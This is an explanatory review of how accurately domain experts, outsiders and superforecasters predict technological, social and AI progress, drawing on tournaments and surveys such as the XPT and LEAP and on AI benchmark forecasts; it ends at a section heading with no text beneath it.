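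The panels also recorded why topics had failed. Technical difficulty was the most common reason, and cost was often the obstacle in energy and transport. In the 1987 and 1992 surveys, about 30% of the failures occurred because a different technology had done the job. For example, respondents in 1992 expected a worldwide network of ISDN (digital telephone) lines by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. A telephone engineer could have judged every technical problem with ISDN correctly and still missed this, because it depended on progress in another field.

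### Political experts outside their own region

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known comparison of experts inside and outside their specialty, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. From the 1980s to 2003, he collected about 82,000 probabilities from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert divided 100% among them.

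Each expert answered questions about the region they studied and about regions they didn't, so Tetlock could compare the same people in both roles without one group being cleverer than the other. The experts did about equally well in both. They were more accurate than undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, but less accurate than simple formulas that projected recent trends. Some knowledge clearly helped, but the benefit stopped growing well before the level of a specialist.

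How the experts thought made more difference. Tetlock called people who explain most things with one big idea hedgehogs, and people who draw on many smaller ideas foxes. According to Collins's notes on the book, *Expert Political judgment*, foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, partly because they changed their minds more when events surprised them. Tetlock measured this by asking experts in advance how likely an event would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule then gives how much they should change their minds.

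Take an invented expert who is 80% confident in her view. She thinks a coup has a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if her rivals are. If the coup happens, her confidence should become

$$\frac{0.8\times0.2}{0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.6}\approx 57\%$$

That is a fall of 23 percentage points. On average, foxes moved 59% of the required distance, which would be about 13 points here, and hedgehogs moved 19%, or about 4 points. Knowing a subject well seems to have made hedgehogs worse at forecasting it. Their long-range forecasts about their own specialty were among the poorest in the study, perhaps because they knew enough to explain away any evidence against their big idea.

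Findings about political forecasts may not apply well to technology, though. Political experts have no equivalent of the Lawson criterion or the threshold theorem, which specify quite precisely what a machine has to achieve. An engineer may also know about unpublished results, and can build part of the machine to see whether it works. This should give technical specialists an advantage over Tetlock's experts. But it helps less in predicting dates, which also depend on budgets and politics, so Tetlock's result is more relevant to those predictions.

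### Economists predicting an experiment

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) tested academics on a question closer to their research. Nearly 10,000 online workers spent ten minutes alternately pressing the "a" and "b" keys, scoring a point for each pair. The instructions came in 18 versions. Some offered money, some promised a donation to charity, and others used psychological methods such as comparing workers with their peers. The researchers gave 208 behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists the results for three versions and asked them to predict the average score for the other 15.

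A single expert was off by 169 points on average, or about 8% of the score. The average of all 208 forecasts was off by only 93 points, and it beat 96% of the individuals. This happens because people's errors partly cancel out. If $f_i$ is each person's forecast, $\bar f$ the average forecast and $y$ the true result, then

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-y)^2-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

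The error of a group's average prediction is the typical individual error minus the disagreement within the group. If the true score is 2,000 and three people predict 1,800, 1,900 and 2,150, their average is 1,950, which is off by 50, although each person is off by at least 100.

Averaging doesn't cancel an error that everybody shares. If the 208 errors had been independent and centred on the truth, averaging would have cut the typical error to about 12 points. It remained at 93, mainly because experts tended to be wrong in the same direction about the same version. Most of the benefit came from the first few people. The average of five experts was off by 114 points, and the average of 20 by 99. This suggests that asking more specialists would do little to correct the optimism in Tichy's surveys.

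DellaVigna and Pope then tested whether experts with more expertise made more accurate forecasts, and found little sign that they did. Behavioural economists did no better than other economists and at most slightly better than psychologists. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, frequently cited researchers were less accurate than others, and PhD students were at least as good as any of them. Experts also did no better on versions whose underlying idea they had written a paper about. This comparison, between each expert's forecasts on familiar and unfamiliar topics, was precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than about 5%.

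The experts hadn't seen this coming. They expected highly cited colleagues to do better than the rest and PhD students to do worse.

The undergraduates, MBA students and online workers, who were furthest from the subject, made larger errors than the academics, and the online workers' errors were much larger. But all the groups ranked the 15 versions about equally well, with an average correlation of around 0.4. When each group's forecasts were averaged, the online workers ranked the versions better than the academics, with a correlation of 0.95 against 0.83. Their errors were large because many of them expected people to press the keys far less than they did. If this carries over to technology, outsiders may be better at judging which of two designs is more promising than at estimating when either will be ready.

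All 208 experts worked in fields that study behaviour, so their specialties were close to one another. They also saw three results in advance, which showed them how hard people work at this task. Without those results, specialists might have been better at guessing this. The lack of benefit from specialising does seem to extend beyond this experiment. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the project's field made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

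### Where publications on the topic helped

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, social scientists who had published on a topic forecast it slightly better than those who hadn't. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments in which teams of scientists received more than three years of monthly American data on up to 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams forecast the remaining six months, with data from the early pandemic as well.

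The organisers scored each forecast by comparing its error with the usual change from one month to the next:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{average size of the forecast's errors}}{\text{average size of past month-to-month changes}}$$

A score of 1 means the forecast missed by as much as the measure normally moves in a month. In the first tournament, the average score ranged from 1.04 to 5.92, depending on the topic. Some of that error was bad luck, because the normal monthly movement was calculated from calmer years.

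A comparison group of 802 members of the public saw the same data, and the scientists were no more accurate overall. The scientists did better on four of the 12 measures, including life satisfaction and political polarisation. They clearly beat all three simple forecasting methods, such as continuing the past trend in a straight line, on only one measure in the first tournament and five in the second.

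Among the scientists, teams with at least one member who had published on the topic made smaller errors. The effect was statistically significant (p = 0.003) but tiny, with topic publications accounting for about 0.7% of the variation in accuracy. Previous experience of forecasting tournaments accounted for about 1%, and confidence was unrelated to accuracy. About half the teams used only theory or intuition, and in the first tournament those teams did no better than the public, while teams that used the data did better. UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* reports that around 80% of the participants had never made forecasts before.

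The benefit the Forecasting Collaborative found is close to zero, so it hardly contradicts DellaVigna and Pope. The studies also made different comparisons: DellaVigna and Pope compared each expert with himself or herself, while the tournaments partly compared different teams, who chose their own topics. Teams may have worked harder on topics they had published on.

### Reviewers near to and far from a proposal

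Knowledge of the subject mattered much more when scientists judged research proposals. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) studied 16,636 evaluations of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder of mostly medical research. The study followed the funded projects for at least five years and measured their publications, citations and public attention.

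They measured domain distance more finely than most researchers do. A language model turned the text of each proposal into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{u}$, that represents its meaning, and did the same for the reviewer's past publications, $\mathbf{v}$. The closeness of the two is

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{u}|\,|\mathbf{v}|}$$

This is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The paper gives the example of a reviewer who specialises in hormones and metabolism:

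| Proposal | Similarity | Share of reviewer–proposal pairs that are less close |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity in patients with brain disorders | 0.41 | 1% |
| Treatment of advanced bowel cancer | 0.78 | 50% |
| Gut bacteria and metabolism | 0.83 | 75% |
| Treatment of pre-diabetes in obese patients | 0.93 | 99% |

Franzoni and colleagues counted the quarter of reviewers closest to a project as experts and divided the scores into five bands. Projects that an expert scored one band worse went on to produce 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. Other reviewers' scores predicted neither. But in a second analysis, which treated closeness as a matter of degree, a score one band worse from a reviewer at an average distance went with 31% fewer citations. It is therefore safer to conclude that predictive ability fades with distance than that outsiders have none.

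Reviewers who had published in Science or Nature had slightly more influence on funding, but their scores did not predict results any better. Ordinary scientists who worked in the relevant part of medicine were apparently better judges than famous scientists from other parts.

Although the experts' scores were more informative, they were further from the truth on average. The expert reviewers were accurate when they disliked a proposal, but much too generous when they liked one. Their scores discriminated well between proposals but were poorly calibrated. Suppose five projects finish in places 1 to 5, where 1 is best. An expert who scores them 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 never puts a worse project ahead of a better one, but is wrong by 1.6 places on average. An outsider who gives every project a 3 is wrong by only 1.2 places on average, but those scores don't help anyone choose between the projects.

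A funder could correct for this by marking down the experts' highest scores. It isn't clear why the experts are generous. They may overrate the importance of their own subject, or they may be trying to steer money towards it. Franzoni and colleagues checked whether the experts preferred novel and therefore riskier projects, and found no sign of it. The cancer researchers described earlier were also more optimistic about their own area. But Krisch, in *Tough Crowd*, reported on a study in which the harshest reviews often came from the people who knew the subject best.

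The analysis has two weaknesses. The foundation funded only about 17% of the proposals, and nobody knows what the others would have achieved, so the evidence that experts are right to say no comes from projects that somebody else on the committee must have liked. Franzoni and colleagues used a statistical correction, but it is valid only if a reviewer's workload affects which proposals get funded and doesn't otherwise affect how the projects turn out. The foundation also didn't assign reviewers at random, so experts may have received proposals that were easier to judge.

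Random assignment would solve the second problem. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) describes a plan to give each of at least 490 biomedical scientists a project either close to or far from their own work, and to ask them to predict its impact. In *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, Franzoni and Stanaj (2026) expected to finish collecting answers in March 2026. They don't seem to have published the results yet.

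### Do superforecasters beat experts?

Superforecasters are generalists with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead. Starting in 2011, the project competed in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and each year it put the top 2% of its forecasters into special teams. They became famous for reportedly beating professional intelligence analysts, who had access to secret information, by about 30%.

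The research consultancy Arb searched for every study that had compared skilled forecasters with experts (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*; the first two names are forum usernames). It found surprisingly few, most of them poor, and concluded that the evidence that skilled forecasters beat experts was much weaker than the claim's popularity suggested. Arb was 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models.

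The 30% figure came from a comparison on 139 questions about world events, and it wasn't a contest between two groups of people using the same method. The analysts traded on an internal prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as the forecast. The Good Judgment Project combined its forecasters' answers with a formula. It gave more weight to people with a good record, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. A common way to do the pushing is

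$$p'=\frac{p^{a}}{p^{a}+(1-p)^{a}}$$

With a = 2, a combined forecast of 70% becomes 84%. The reasoning is that if many people each have different evidence and all lean the same way, someone with all the evidence would be more confident than any of them. When the project's forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of their answers did notably worse. The formula therefore seems to explain much of the 30%. The researchers chose it as the best of about 20 after seeing the results, though several others came close.

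A reader of Arb's review pointed out that the formula behind the winning forecast had used answers from thousands of ordinary participants and only a few dozen superforecasters. Arb's reviewers disagreed at first, but corrected their text after checking with Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. Another reader doubted whether the analysts were experts on the questions they answered, since a specialist in the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the price of the rouble.

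Only one study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts in the way the reviewers wanted. It was unpublished, and the forecasters did about 3% better. In the study the reviewers considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The reviewers left out *Expert Political Judgment* because nobody had identified skilled amateur forecasters when Tetlock did that research.

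Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the studies in the review included no superforecasters, and said that combining superforecasters with experts gives the best results. The objection is fair, but it also means that superforecasters' advantage over experts was largely untested in 2022. The reviewers suspected, with only 40% confidence, that knowledge would matter more in a technical subject such as machine learning, where forecasters have to understand the research to predict its direction. Later in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put the same questions, some of them about AI, to superforecasters and domain experts.

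### The comparison nobody has made

No published study seems to have scored scientists' forecasts about technologies and compared the scores by the scientists' distance from the subject. The Delphi surveys cover technologies, but the checks of their forecasts against outcomes group all respondents together. The studies that separate insiders from outsiders scored their judgments about elections, key-pressing tasks, public opinion or citations. Franzoni and colleagues came closest, because they used a graded measure of distance and real scientific projects, but their outcome was citations, and a project can earn many citations without producing anything that works.

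Researchers could probably do the missing study without a new survey. Respondents to the 1993 German survey rated their own knowledge of each topic, and most of the dates they predicted have passed. If the individual answers still exist, researchers could check whether the optimistic specialists were right.

| Study | Measure of distance | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tichy | self-rated knowledge | none, only the forecasts | specialists more optimistic |
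| Brandes | none, whole panel | British technology forecasts, checked in 2006 | far fewer came true than expected |
| Yokoo | none, whole panel | Japanese technology forecasts, 1971–1992 | about 70% at least partly realised |
| Tetlock | own region or another | political and economic events | about equal |
| DellaVigna and Pope | field, rank, citations, papers on the topic | effort in 15 versions of a task | no benefit among academics; non-experts worse on amounts, equal on order |
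| DellaVigna and Vivalt | expertise in the field | results of 66 social science projects | no benefit |
| Forecasting Collaborative | publications on the topic | 12 American social trends | very small benefit |
| Franzoni and colleagues | similarity of texts | publications, citations, public attention | close reviewers more predictive, but too generous |
| technicalities and colleagues | experts or skilled generalists | mostly world events and health | about equal, on little evidence |

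## Forecasts of AI progress by AI researchers, other experts and generalists

The XPT comes closer than any of those studies to directly comparing specialists' and outsiders' forecasts about AI, although its outsiders were mostly superforecasters, not scientists from other fields. The AI specialists gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the progress that followed. But specialists in climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and that faster progress did not happen, so it is hard to tell whether the AI specialists knew more or were just more optimistic.

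### Four surprises about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose members include Tetlock, ran the XPT from June to October 2022. The 169 participants first forecast alone and then joined teams, where they exchanged arguments and could revise their answers. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A companion post by Rose Hadshar reverses the two numbers, but its tables include answers from 88 superforecasters, which is more than 80, so Williams must be right. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The organisers recruited some experts through groups that work on existential risk, so the AI experts may have expected faster progress than AI researchers in general.

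By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* highlights four about AI. Three concerned language models' scores on the tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of school and professional subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

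| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters | Experts' odds ÷ superforecasters' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.7 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 4.3 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 3.1 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 4.0 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but they still gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. If we treat the outcomes as yes-or-no events, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

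All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so anyone who guessed that correctly would have done well on every question. The results are therefore closer to one surprise than to four, and a single surprise of this size favours the experts by a factor of about three. If the outcomes had been unrelated, multiplying the probabilities would make the full set about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

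On green technology, domain experts were less accurate than superforecasters because they expected more progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected more progress than the generalists, much as Tichy found in Delphi surveys.

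Over all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters, experts answering in their own domain, experts answering outside it, and generalists who study existential risk were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference could be due to chance. Answering outside one's specialty therefore seems to have made little difference overall. AI specialists may still have been more accurate on the AI questions, with their errors on other subjects cancelling out that advantage in the total.

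Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. But individual participants, expert or not, failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or continuing the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

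The organisers couldn't wait until 2050 or 2100 to reward accurate long-range forecasts, so they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Hadshar reports that superforecasters did better at this than experts and tended to be more sceptical of fast progress. Anyone who had used these scores in 2022 to decide whose forecasts of AI benchmarks to trust would have chosen the less accurate group. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts, so they may have scored well simply because they knew one another's views.

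Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that AI experts and superforecasters did little to change each other's views on long-range questions during four months of discussion. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with views on long-range risk, so it doesn't help much in choosing between the two estimates.

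### When AI would match virologists

The institute's next study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, who knew the task well but mostly did not work on AI, and 22 leading generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. This test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

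Most participants in both groups expected this to happen after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. In *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and o3 scored 43.8%. Since so little time had passed, the participants' error probably came partly from underestimating what AI could already do.

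The biologists made this error despite their knowledge of virology. The study had no separate group of AI researchers, so it's unclear whether they would have done better. A survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI, suggests that they might not have. At the start of 2025, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high that year, which it did.

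People can also expect too much of AI in biology. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of an experiment in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. The experimenters randomly gave some novices both AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet.

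| Median forecast of novices who complete all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated beginners, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn. The gap between their two medians is 10 percentage points, hardly more than the superforecasters' 8, so they weren't clearly worse at judging what AI would add. The groups are also small, so the differences between them may be partly luck.

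AI passed a written test of laboratory skill years earlier than forecast, but models from the same year did not measurably help beginners do laboratory work. Expecting fast progress in general would have made forecasts more accurate for the test but less accurate for the experiment with beginners.

### Dates for human-level AI since 1973

In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 63 people working in or around AI when machines would reach adult human intelligence. One answered ten years, 16 answered 20 years, 20 answered 50 years and 26 thought it would take longer. The 17 who expected it by 1993 were wrong, and the 26 who thought it would take more than 50 years were right, on most definitions, that it wouldn't happen by 2023.

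Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared a collection of published predictions about AI and found little difference in accuracy between experts and non-experts. In *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, Armstrong relayed Sotala's observation that respondents to Michie's poll had been noticeably more pessimistic than experts who published predictions unprompted. People who expect a breakthrough soon have more reason to write about it, but one poll is thin evidence for that pattern. The comparison of experts and non-experts has the same weakness as the table of missed fusion dates, because it could count only failures.

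Surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences don't rely on forecasts volunteered by people with something to announce. In the largest such surveys, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 13-year shift between the last two surveys came after ChatGPT's release.

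The wording of the question affected forecasts more than the year it was asked. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers forecast that machines would do every task better than people by 2047, but that it would not be possible to automate every occupation fully until 2116. A machine that does every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. Because wording alone can produce a 69-year gap, a difference of a few years between AI researchers and another group means little.

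Conference surveys still miss people who don't reply, and they seldom include other kinds of expert. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to fix both problems. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel (LEAP) has put monthly questions to computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Each question has precise rules for deciding the answer, and the institute pays participants more for accurate forecasts.

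Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four kinds of expert. Superforecasters mostly agreed with them but expected slightly less progress, and the public expected even less. For example, the median expert predicted that AI would score 75% on the FrontierMath problems by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 50%. The heads of the leading AI companies were much more optimistic than any of these groups, predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

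Non-response is still a problem. Only 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals on the institute's list took part, or about 3%, compared with 8% to 11% in the other expert groups. The institute reweighted the answers to match the full group it had set out to survey, and its main results didn't change. But reweighting can correct only for characteristics the institute knows about, and it doesn't know how optimistic the people who ignored the invitation were.

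### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

Events have already tested one of LEAP's long-range forecasts. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians had solved only one since the prizes began in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, with similar answers from every kind of expert, the superforecasters and the public. In September 2026, as Computational Complexity reported, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes. In November 2026, about 14 months after the forecast, the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Torres described, which a mathematician found with Claude, settled another.

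The panel's reasons resemble the three things outsiders usually rely on. Some respondents made a version of an impossibility argument, saying that current language models only match patterns and that solving a prize problem would require an entirely new design. Others used a reference class, noting that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years. Many respondents with high forecasts relied on a specialist's statement in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk.

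The reference class alone nearly reproduces the earlier forecasts. If solutions arrive at random at a rate of one every 25 years, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

$$1-e^{-t/25}$$

From September 2025, that gives 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, with or without AI. The panel's forecasts of 10% and 20% therefore allowed for almost no acceleration. However, some respondents gave low figures for the early dates partly because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award.

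Forecasts varied far more between individual experts than between professions. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Knowing only whether an expert was a computer scientist or an economist would not have helped, but knowing which individuals to ask would have helped a great deal.

### What the groups expect now

On some questions, superforecasters were no longer more sceptical than experts by spring 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May in which panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The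 superforecasters' average was still lower, but it had risen about twice as much, which fits Tetlock's finding that good forecasters readily change their minds.

The survey also asked when AI would be able to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such AI existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters gave the same chance and a median date of 2047. Both dates assume that it happens this century. If the 20% chance that it doesn't is included, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050, and an even chance only in the late 2050s.

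A shorter-range question used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The measure is the length of the longest software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that experts expected by the end of the year had happened before the survey closed.

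The groups' median forecasts, with what has happened since, compare as follows:

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem (asked in 2025) | 10% by 2027 | similar | similar | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time (2026) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | about 3 hours by May 2026 |
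| AI outperforms strong professionals in all non-physical occupations, if this century (2026) | 2050 | 2047 | not given | unresolved |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply (2023) | 2047, AI authors | not asked | not asked | unresolved |

Some of LEAP's figures are easy to misread. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question asked experts to predict what share of the panel would choose "rapid" to describe the situation in 2030. The average would be 23% if every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid". After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

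### Knowledge, optimism or selection

The AI experts may have done better in the XPT because they had followed language models closely, and the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT made the technology widely familiar. This would also explain why the gap between experts and superforecasters later narrowed or reversed, since superforecasters could by then see what the experts had seen earlier. If so, specialists have an advantage mainly while the important evidence is hard for outsiders to find or interpret.

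The results also fit a general leaning towards fast progress. The experts' odds were 2.7 to 4.3 times the superforecasters' on all four AI questions, so a superforecaster could have come close to the experts' answers by multiplying their own odds by about 3.4, without learning anything about the individual tests. This leaning may have rested on knowledge, because some people had good reasons to believe, correctly, that language models were about to improve quickly. But the climate specialists also leaned towards fast progress, and they were wrong.

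Forecast errors can help to separate a leaning from more detailed knowledge. If $e_j$ is the error on question j and $\bar e$ is the average error over n questions, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j^2=\bar e^{\,2}+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(e_j-\bar e)^2$$

The first term on the right comes from forecasts being too high or too low on average. The second measures how badly the forecaster judged which questions would go better or worse than the rest. Shifting every forecast by the same amount can remove the first term, but reducing the second requires knowing something about the particular questions.

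The survey of 421 people mentioned earlier provides an example. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as mostly junior people with some experience in AI, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for four tests scored in percentages were:

| Test | Forecast for 2025 | Result | Error in points |
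|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | −20 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |

The average error is −6.6 points, so even these enthusiasts slightly underestimated progress. This underestimation accounts for 28% of the average squared error, and the rest comes from misjudging the tests relative to one another. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder forecasts than the others but were no more accurate. This suggests that optimism alone was not enough to forecast AI well in 2025, although optimism may matter less for forecasts a year ahead than for those a decade ahead. The respondents' optimism about the tests also didn't extend to revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and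 xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

No outsiders answered the same survey, so it can't show whether experience in AI helped. A better test would put the same questions to AI researchers and scientists from other fields, and include many on which AI might disappoint, such as whether it helps novices in a laboratory. If the researchers' only advantage were optimism about AI, they would do no better than the other scientists on those questions, and might do worse. If they knew more, their forecasts would be lower where AI later disappointed and higher where it succeeded.

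Comparing people with similar knowledge but different employers can help show whether financial interest affects forecasts. In LEAP, which allows a rough version of this comparison, industry professionals gave much the same forecasts as academics and economists. Working in the industry therefore doesn't seem to raise people's forecasts much, at least among the few who agreed to take part and whose pay for the survey depended on accuracy. The company heads who predict human-level AI by 2029 have a larger stake and speak in public, where a bold forecast can attract investors and staff. They may also know about unreleased models. Researchers at the same companies see those models too but don't have to promote them, so scoring both groups' predictions for specific dates would help separate the effect of promotion from that of inside knowledge.

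To measure selection bias, a survey organiser would have to choose AI researchers at random and persuade nearly all of them to answer. Murphy and colleagues note that respondents to the 2016 survey of published AI researchers had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than non-respondents, and that researchers with either characteristic tended to forecast human-level AI sooner. The survey therefore probably made the field seem to expect human-level AI earlier than it did.

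More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. Domain experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. A yes would favour the experts, but it would also be another case of the more optimistic group being right. The 2030 questions about hydrogen and carbon capture may be a better test of whether specialists can tell when to expect less progress.

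## How much weight an AI forecast should give to out-of-field opinion

Anyone who needs a single forecast about AI has to reconcile the answers of groups that disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that domain experts in the XPT gave an average probability of 24.6% to four AI advances that later happened, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. Someone who had both figures in 2022 could have adopted the specialists' answer, averaged the two, or favoured the people who had been more accurate in the past. Another option is to split a question into parts and ask a different field about each.

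### Defer to specialists, or count everyone equally

The case for deferring to specialists is that they have seen more of the evidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argues that these researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess because they are familiar with the technology and how it progresses. An outsider who disagrees with them usually knows less, which is Ballantyne's reason for telling trespassers to be less confident. But deferring to specialists also means accepting any optimism they share, and the report warns that AI researchers have no unusual skill at forecasting. It recommends using their answers alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of forecasting experts.

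The case for equal weights is mostly empirical. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and finds that simple averages are hard to beat. In M4, a large forecasting competition, an equally weighted combination came third for yearly data. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because weights calculated from past errors ought to do better.

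The likely explanation is that nobody knows the best weights and has to estimate them from a limited number of past errors. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, give the price of doing so. If $\hat w$ is the estimated weight and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two forecasts, the variance of the combined forecast grows by

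$$\mathrm{var}(\hat w)\,\mathrm{var}(y_1-y_2)$$

Equal weights avoid this cost because nobody has to estimate them.

Most of this research combined statistical models of economic and business data, and two such models probably differ less in quality than an AI researcher's and a geologist's judgments about AI. Even with these models, the average isn't always more accurate than its components. Kim and colleagues cite a re-examination of an earlier competition, M3, in which a combination beat two of its three components only a little more than half the time.

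Equal weighting also depends on whether people or groups are counted. If 50 AI researchers and 950 other scientists answer a survey and each person counts equally, the AI researchers get 5% of the weight. If the organisers average each group separately and then average the two results, the AI researchers get 50%. Organisers who haven't thought about this still influence the weights when they decide whom to invite.

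### Weight by past accuracy

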